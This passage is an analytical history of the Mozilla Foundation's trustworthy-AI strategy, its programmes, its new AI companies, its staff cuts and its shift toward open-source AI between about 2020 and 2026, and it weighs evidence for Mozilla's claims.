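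Fundraising was the clearest success. The philanthropic funders Luminate and Siegel paid for the core of a new Data Futures Lab, which would support experiments in data stewardship. But most of the targets measured the Foundation's activities or the number of people it reached. Even the 22,000 who "shared information" were users of the RegretsReporter extension, and most people who installed it contributed only a count of the videos they watched.

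### Three themes for 2021

The Foundation could not work on 16 short-term outcomes at once, and staff had learned in their first year with the plan which parts were too vague. In Mozilla Foundation board slides of November 2020, they reported that guidelines for AI were "too abstract and broad" a field for Mozilla, because the most interesting partners wanted to work on actual projects. By the final version of the white paper, they had therefore changed the first short-term outcome in the theory of change from the emergence of clear guidelines to the emergence of "best practices".

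For the next three years, the foundation chose to focus on transparency, data stewardship and bias. The focus on transparency grew out of the campaigns on YouTube and political advertising. Staff likened data stewardship, a young field with much talk and few working examples, to open source in the mid-1990s. They picked bias because the public had responded strongly to it in 2020, a year of protests over racial justice. They admitted that there was no real consumer demand for less biased AI, since nobody could yet offer people concrete ways to deal with the problem.

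This narrowed the subject, but the ambitions stayed large. According to the February 2021 slides, by 2023 widely used consumer products would have robust features explaining their AI, and developers would routinely use tools to find and fix bias. Several first-year targets still had an "X" in place of a number.

By November 2021 staff had recorded results against their targets, and progress was uneven. They wanted 100 AI practitioners to publicly endorse Mozilla's best practices for transparency, but none had, because the research behind the practices was only starting. Three of seven planned data projects were under way. On bias, they counted 33,000 contributions towards a target of 50,000 participants, all from volunteers who recorded or checked speech for Common Voice in 15 under-served languages. Such recordings can make speech technology work for more people, but they do little to show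 whether the public would join a campaign about biased AI.

### The Internet Health Report turns to AI

In the same November slides, staff listed the next Internet Health Report, with an "expanded focus on AI around the world", under all three themes. They also wrote that every programme would try harder to reach policymakers and people who build AI. According to Mozilla's history of the series, the report narrowed its focus to AI after the Foundation's programmes did.

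Mozilla released the new edition on 18 July 2022 as both a website of research and charts and a five-episode season of the podcast *IRL*. Mozilla revived the podcast for this edition with colleagues from Firefox, and Bridget Todd, who hosts a podcast about women and the internet, presented the season. Mozilla chose audio so that builders and policymakers could speak for themselves, according to its *Internet Health Report 2022* (2022). More than 150 people gave advice, and 19 speakers from a dozen countries appeared in the episodes. Mozilla's press release, *AI in Real Life* (2022), puts the number of contributors at 20.

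Mozilla's main claim was that the greatest challenge to the internet's health was a growing gap in power between those who benefit from AI and those it harms. Solana Larsen, the report's editor, argued that centralised control of AI "doesn't work to the advantage of the majority of people", and that technology needed to grow outside big companies and venture-funded start-ups.

The episode *The Tech We Won't Build* is about people in large technology companies who objected to military and surveillance work. One of them, Laura Nolan, left Google in Ireland after the company asked her to support a military surveillance project that used AI. Her first-hand account is good evidence of what Google asked for and why she refused. It doesn't show how many of her colleagues agreed with her, and an episode about people who refused is a poor guide to why others stayed. Military and surveillance work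 also fell outside the white paper's focus on consumer technology.

*When an Algorithm Is Your Boss* is closer to that focus. It introduces listeners to delivery drivers who work for apps in Quito, Ecuador, and features Eduardo Meneses, an activist for gig workers. It covers protests over pay and conditions, and cooperatives as a way for workers to regain control. Drivers are the best people to explain how an app governs their working day, but a few interviews cannot separate the effects of the algorithm from those of the company's pay policy, or show whether cooperatives pay more and survive. The Foundation also had its own interest in cooperatives, since its staff had asked the board in November 2021 to approve grants of $100,000 each to two drivers' cooperatives.

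The other episodes dealt with maps and satellite data, election disinformation, and bias in medical data. In one, a researcher in South Africa used satellite images and machine learning to study how apartheid still shapes the layout of townships, an example of AI used to help people it might otherwise leave out.

Personal stories suit a report about who has power, but they are not enough to support its main claim. To show that the gap was growing, Mozilla would have had to measure both gains and harms over several years. It highlighted charts on private investment by country, Amazon's profits and the secrecy of large platforms, which bear mostly on who gains. The report also could not show that this was the internet's *top* problem, because it did not compare AI with anything else.

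The 2019 edition covered the health of the internet across all five of Mozilla's issues, with about a quarter of it devoted to AI. It appeared in four languages, and an academic publisher released it as a free book. The 2022 edition covered AI in more depth and gave more room to people outside the United States and Europe, but it appeared only in English. Mozilla had already stopped translating the report with the previous edition, which seemed inconsistent with its finding that YouTube served people worse outside English-speaking countries.

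Mozilla called the 2022 report the fifth edition, which is correct if the count includes the 2017 prototype and the editions of 2018, 2019 and 2021, but not a special issue on smart homes. Mozilla sometimes labels the 2021 edition "2020", the year it covered, which makes the series look more regular than it was. The 2022 edition was evidently the last. Mozilla's history of the series ends with it, is written entirely in the past tense, and refers to the "onetime" team that produced it.

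Four months after the report came out, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and public debate about AI moved to chatbots. The episodes had covered earlier systems that ranked posts, assigned deliveries, analysed images and monitored people.

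## New companies, a smaller Foundation and new AI priorities, 2022 to 2025

Until 2022 the Foundation worked on AI mainly through campaigns, research, fellowships and grants. Mozilla then set up an investment fund and an AI company, and by 2025 it wanted each of its operating organisations to have a major AI product or programme. Over the same period the Foundation cut its staff and moved away from campaigning towards data sets and education.

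### Mozilla Ventures and Mozilla.ai

Mozilla planned both ventures before ChatGPT came out. In July 2021 its leaders identified talent, innovation and influence as weaknesses to work on. By October they had a first plan for a fund and an "AI institute", and in January 2022 they agreed on a start-up budget of $25 million, according to Mozilla Foundation board slides of October 2022. The money came from the Corporation as well as the Foundation, so income from Firefox helped pay for the ventures.

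Staff justified the fund and the company to the directors largely by their benefits to Mozilla itself. The fund, Mozilla Ventures, would invest in "Mozilla-like companies" to spur innovation, increase Mozilla's influence and bring lessons back into the organisation. The company, Mozilla.ai, would be a home for open source tools and data sets that advanced trustworthy AI, "as a way to attract talent and grow our influence". Staff deferred explaining how either would serve Mozilla's public mission to business plans due in early 2023.

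By October 2022 the fund had put about $3.8 million into four deals and was considering three more. Themis AI was developing software that reveals bias and uncertainty in AI models, and Lelapa AI was working on translation between South African languages. Webacy protected people's digital assets from theft and loss, which had little to do with AI. Mozilla announced the fund that November, with Mohamed Nanabhay as managing partner.

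Mozilla launched Mozilla.ai on 22 March 2023 with $30 million, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. The launch post, *Introducing Mozilla.ai* (2023), promised an open source AI ecosystem with "agency, accountability, and openness at its core". Agency and accountability were the Foundation's two long-term outcomes. The post also included openness, which the Foundation had dropped from that list in 2019.

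Most of the $30 million was probably not a response to the excitement over chatbots. According to the October 2022 slides, staff had budgeted $5 million for AI pilots, spent only $200,000 and used the rest to capitalise the company. The directors had committed a further $25 million, on condition that they approved the company's business plan. Together these sums come to almost $30 million.

Mozilla.ai received the money through the Foundation but was separate from both the Foundation and the Corporation, according to Data Centre Solutions' *Mozilla invests $30M to launch Mozilla.ai*. Its first board consisted of Karim Lakhani of Harvard, Navrina Singh of the company Credo, and Surman, who chaired it. Moez Draief, a computer scientist who had worked at Imperial College and the London School of Economics, ran the company.

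In *Mozilla wants to do for A.I. what it did for web browsers*, Surman and Draief (2023) argued that a few technology companies were using AI to tighten their control of cloud computing, and that if they succeeded, changing the market would become nearly impossible. Surman and Draief wanted an open source toolkit that would give any developer AI that was "trustworthy by default". Mozilla.ai would start with a "trust layer" on top of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. One early project, with outside researchers, was software to help people notice when an AI system was making things up.

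A tool that catches a chatbot's errors can give its users more control, but it leaves the model and the computers it runs on with the same few companies. Surman and Draief looked to others to solve that part of the problem, including governments that might build public research clouds.

The company began as a research project but soon became a start-up "looking to build commercial value around open-source AI", as Surman put it in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Taking Open Source Into the AI Era*. In a strategy dated June 2025, Mozilla (2025) described its main product as a platform that would help developers combine open source AI tools. It also conceded that Mozilla "has yet to become a player in its own right" in the field.

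### The review of December 2023

While the new companies were starting up, the Foundation reconsidered its own programmes. In slides for the board meeting of 14 December 2023, its staff divided the AI work into three phases. They had established the theory of change in 2019 and narrowed the work to specific themes in 2021, and from 2024 they planned to "amplify voice and increase impact".

This timeline starts with trustworthy AI and leaves out internet health. Four years earlier, in February 2020, staff had described a strategy that began in 2016 with internet health, and had presented AI as the current focus within it.

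Staff could point to some influence on public policy. They had advised the European Commission and regulators in four countries on the Digital Services Act, and a Commission report on researchers' access to platform data cited Mozilla nine times. Staff attributed this to their policy work and more than three years of campaigns aimed at Google. But the report summarized responses to a call for evidence, so the citations are stronger evidence that officials read Mozilla's advice than that they followed it. Mozilla's influence was clearer when US Senator Ed Markey cited the *Privacy Not Included* guide's research on cars as he demanded information from 14 car companies about their data practices.

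Other projects fell behind. Staff had wanted 15 demonstrated uses of Common Voice recordings in less dominant languages but had six. They had not published planned guidelines on open data sets because they lacked the people to write them, and they had postponed a report on tools for auditing AI to 2024.

For 2024 they proposed three priorities, "where we have the most traction":

- Civil society: work with groups around the world to build political power and change the public story about AI.
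- Builders: connect technologists from diverse backgrounds, trained in responsible computing, with organisations working on more trustworthy technology.
- Building blocks: create and fund data sets for AI, especially open source ones and ones that communities run themselves.

Each priority corresponded to one of the 16 short-term outcomes in the 2020 white paper. Transparency and bias, two of the 2021 themes, no longer had their own headings. None of the three outcomes came from the paper's fourth front, regulation, although Mozilla had argued in 2020 that it needed progress on all four fronts. Regulation remained in Mozilla's plans through a policy team that now covered all its organisations, but it was no longer a main goal of the Foundation's programmes.

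The third priority had the most concrete plan. In 2023 the Foundation had given more than $1.3 million to technology projects, including a data licence that lets Māori speakers keep control of recordings of their language. Staff intended to double such funding. They argued that these projects were essential but not necessarily profitable, so nobody else would pay for them.

Staff had planned to raise $44.1 million between 2023 and 2025 but now expected to raise $28.9 million. They proposed a hiring freeze and slower spending until a new executive director could draw up a budget.

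### Openness and competition come to the front

The same slides describe a framework that the boards of the Foundation and the Corporation had developed together that autumn. It set four "imperatives" for all of Mozilla, and the one on technology was to "show that open source AI can be trustworthy AI". Staff defined this as building things that were trustworthy, commercially successful and useful to people everywhere. They warned that Mozilla would miss its chance to reshape the internet unless it quickly became a significant player in AI.

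In the slides, staff acknowledged that Mozilla was "not yet a known brand on AI". Its largest problem, they wrote, was that it was still early in developing AI technology and products. They had mostly left placeholders where the slides should have listed what each organisation would do about AI in 2024.

Mozilla emphasized open source partly for political reasons. Staff believed that the largest AI companies were portraying open source AI as dangerous and that policymakers and journalists were listening. Critics of open models have a serious argument, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and its developer cannot take it back. Mozilla's policy team set out to argue that "responsible openness" makes AI safer and encourages innovation. It wanted governments to trust Mozilla on openness, competition and accountability.

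*Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, released in February 2024, updated the 2020 white paper. Staff had planned it as a fresh statement of Mozilla's views that people across the organisation could draw on. It kept the original's four fronts and made a stronger case for open source and for competition with the largest companies. *Public AI*, a paper published that September, went further by calling for shared resources such as open data and computing power, AI projects that put the public's interests first, and tools that everyone can use.

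The Foundation had put monopoly first on its list of problems in 2020, but its best-known AI work had dealt with how companies treated their users. In the new argument, the main remedy for bad AI was for other people to build alternatives. Outsiders can inspect an open system, which can help make its users accountable but does not guarantee it. If a bank used an open source model to refuse loans unfairly, applicants would still need a law or a campaign to hold the bank to account.

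### A new executive director and the cuts of 2024

Mozilla announced on 15 May 2024 that Nabiha Syed would become the Foundation's executive director. Syed, a lawyer, had been chief executive of The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology. In a Mozilla Foundation post about the appointment, Surman wrote that Syed's first task would be to "supercharge" the trustworthy AI work, and listed three areas that closely match the December priorities. Syed therefore inherited an AI plan that staff had drafted before the board finished choosing a director.

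Surman became the Foundation's full-time president, responsible for the whole group of Mozilla organisations, including the two new ones. Syed took over the Foundation's charitable programmes, advocacy and fundraising from 1 July. Surman put the programmes at $30 million a year in total, but did not say how much of that went to AI.

On 30 October 2024, Syed told staff by email that the Foundation was closing its advocacy and global programmes divisions and cutting about 30% of its jobs. Tech.co's *Mozilla Foundation Makes Lay Offs for Second Time in 2024* (2024) put the Foundation's staff at around 120, which would mean about 36 people lost their jobs. According to TechRadar's *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30% of staff, ends advocacy work*, Syed wrote that the moment required "laser focus" and that the Foundation sometimes had to give up good earlier work because it would not lead to "the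 next peak". Mozilla did not give money as the reason, but staff had warned the board about fundraising less than a year earlier.

Several news outlets concluded that the Foundation was giving up advocacy. SiliconANGLE's *Mozilla's open internet advocacy efforts falter* (2024) described the programmes as completely shut down, and Quinn wrote in *Mozilla Foundation Axes Staff, Halting Advocacy Efforts* that the decision put Mozilla's work for a healthier internet at risk. Brandon Borrman, Mozilla's vice president of communications, rejected this reading, telling Engadget (2024) that advocacy was "still a central tenet" of the Foundation's work and that Mozilla was "revisiting our approach to it".

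Later evidence supports parts of both accounts. Syed's late 2024 essay, *Imagining, co-creating and translating our way to a better tech future*, described a "Community and Campaigns" team that would organise fellows and campaigns, and the Foundation still presents advocacy as part of its work. But it no longer has a vice president of advocacy, the post Ashley Boyd held during the Venmo campaign. The nearest title on its leadership page is director of mobilisation, a lower-ranking post, and presumably fewer people now work on campaigns.

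In the essay, Syed also asked whether some uses of AI are worth having, a question that had hardly featured in the earlier plans. Syed wanted AI to be "worthy" of the water, energy, time and brainpower that go into it, and pointed to the Foundation's support for CodeCarbon, open source software that helps developers track the carbon footprint of their code. The white paper had listed environmental harm among its seven problems, but none of the 2021 themes addressed it.

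### The plan for 2026 to 2028

Mitchell Baker left Mozilla in February 2025. Baker (2025) wrote in a farewell post that Mozilla's next era would focus on managing its portfolio of organisations. That month, Tech Brew (2025) reported that the Foundation was changing its strategy and brand to put AI "front and center".

The portfolio strategy of June 2025, which Mozilla made public in November, divides the work into three areas:

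| Area | Aim | Main organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Developer platforms | Open source AI that can compete with the largest companies | Mozilla.ai, with investments through Mozilla Ventures |
| Consumer products | AI products that people trust and control | Mozilla Corporation (Firefox) and MZLA (the email program Thunderbird) |
| Public interest AI | Technology that markets neglect, built with communities, governments and philanthropists | Mozilla Foundation's programmes |

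The Foundation was responsible for the third area. Mozilla kept three established programmes there: Common Voice, the Responsible Computing Challenge and the fellowships. It wanted the Foundation to become a steward of "public interest AI infrastructure", meaning data, models and other shared resources that public institutions would maintain, much as Wikipedia maintains its encyclopedia. It also planned to relaunch MozFest, create an education network, award more technical grants and work with governments that wanted AI they could own and control.

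Mozilla wrote that much of the Foundation's work since 2019 had "focused on the downsides and risks of technology", and that resources needed to shift to building AI that serves a broader public. It still planned to speak to governments, but it listed the perception that the Foundation was "advocacy, not tech-focused" as an obstacle. That is hard to reconcile with Borrman's assurance seven months earlier that advocacy was central.

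Syed set out the Foundation's side of the plan in a letter on 5 August 2025. According to the summary on the Foundation's *Press Center* page, the letter committed it to community-led data infrastructure, wider access to technology education, and convening and storytelling. The Foundation is building the data infrastructure mainly through the Mozilla Data Collective, which has its own vice president. Surman was evidently describing the Collective when he told Axios (2025) about a new social enterprise, "essentially a Wikipedia for ethical training data", where communities would own and share their data sets.

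The Foundation also changed its mission statement and now describes itself as a nonprofit "building a better technology future" that is "powered by people, open by design, fueled by imagination". It promises alternatives to "extractive systems", and the statement mentions neither AI nor the internet. The wording is broad enough to outlast any one technology, but it is less specific than "trustworthy AI" about what the Foundation wants to change.

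Of the two original outcomes, Mozilla's strategy retained agency more clearly than accountability. Its two aims for the wider world are to empower people with technology that gives them agency and choice, and to decentralise the technology industry. Neither is to make companies answer for harm, although in 2025 Surman still named accountability as half of what makes AI trustworthy.

### Should the money go to Firefox?

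Some Firefox users have complained in online discussions that Mozilla spends money on AI and executive pay while it cuts jobs and neglects its browser. Firefox was still losing millions of users a month in June 2026, according to TechSpot's *Firefox has an ambitious new roadmap*.

In its annual report, *State of Mozilla 2025*, Mozilla wrote that it was still investing in Firefox and Thunderbird while it tried to do "for AI what we did for the web". In its portfolio strategy, Mozilla also argues that new AI products would protect Firefox by providing other sources of income. The Corporation gets about 85% of its revenue from search, and Mozilla expects search advertising to decline sharply as people turn to AI for answers.

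That is a good reason to find new income, but a weaker reason to expect it from AI. Mozilla called its bets outside search and advertising "very early" and admitted to a "mixed track record" of turning ideas into results. But the $30 million for Mozilla.ai was only about 2% of Mozilla's $1.3 billion in reserves, so launching the company is very unlikely to have left the browser short of money.

The objection applies less to the Foundation's own programmes. Mozilla wrote that these are "core to our tax-exempt status" and must keep pace with its growing investment returns, which limits how much of the programmes' budget Mozilla could move to a commercial browser. Donors and other foundations also pay for part of the work. Surman promised that AI in Firefox would be optional, so people could open a separate AI window and choose their own model, or keep using the browser without AI features.

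### Where the plan led in 2026

Mozilla's strategy called for "truly new things" from 2026, and the most visible work that followed was on open source AI. In July Mozilla published the first edition of *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which compares open models with closed ones. In September it put $5 million into a Canadian government-backed project with Mila, a Montreal research institute, to build open source AI for businesses, as Nichols (2026) reported for BetaKit.

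Surman set out the thinking in August 2026, in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI*. The post presents a framework that grew out of a 2024 meeting of more than 40 researchers, developers and policy experts, which Mozilla organised with Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics. The framework treats openness as a matter of degree, since a developer may release a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) but keep the training data secret. It also judges safety by the whole system around a model, including its safeguards and how people deploy it. It does not recommend a single level of openness, and leaves developers and regulators to weigh each case.
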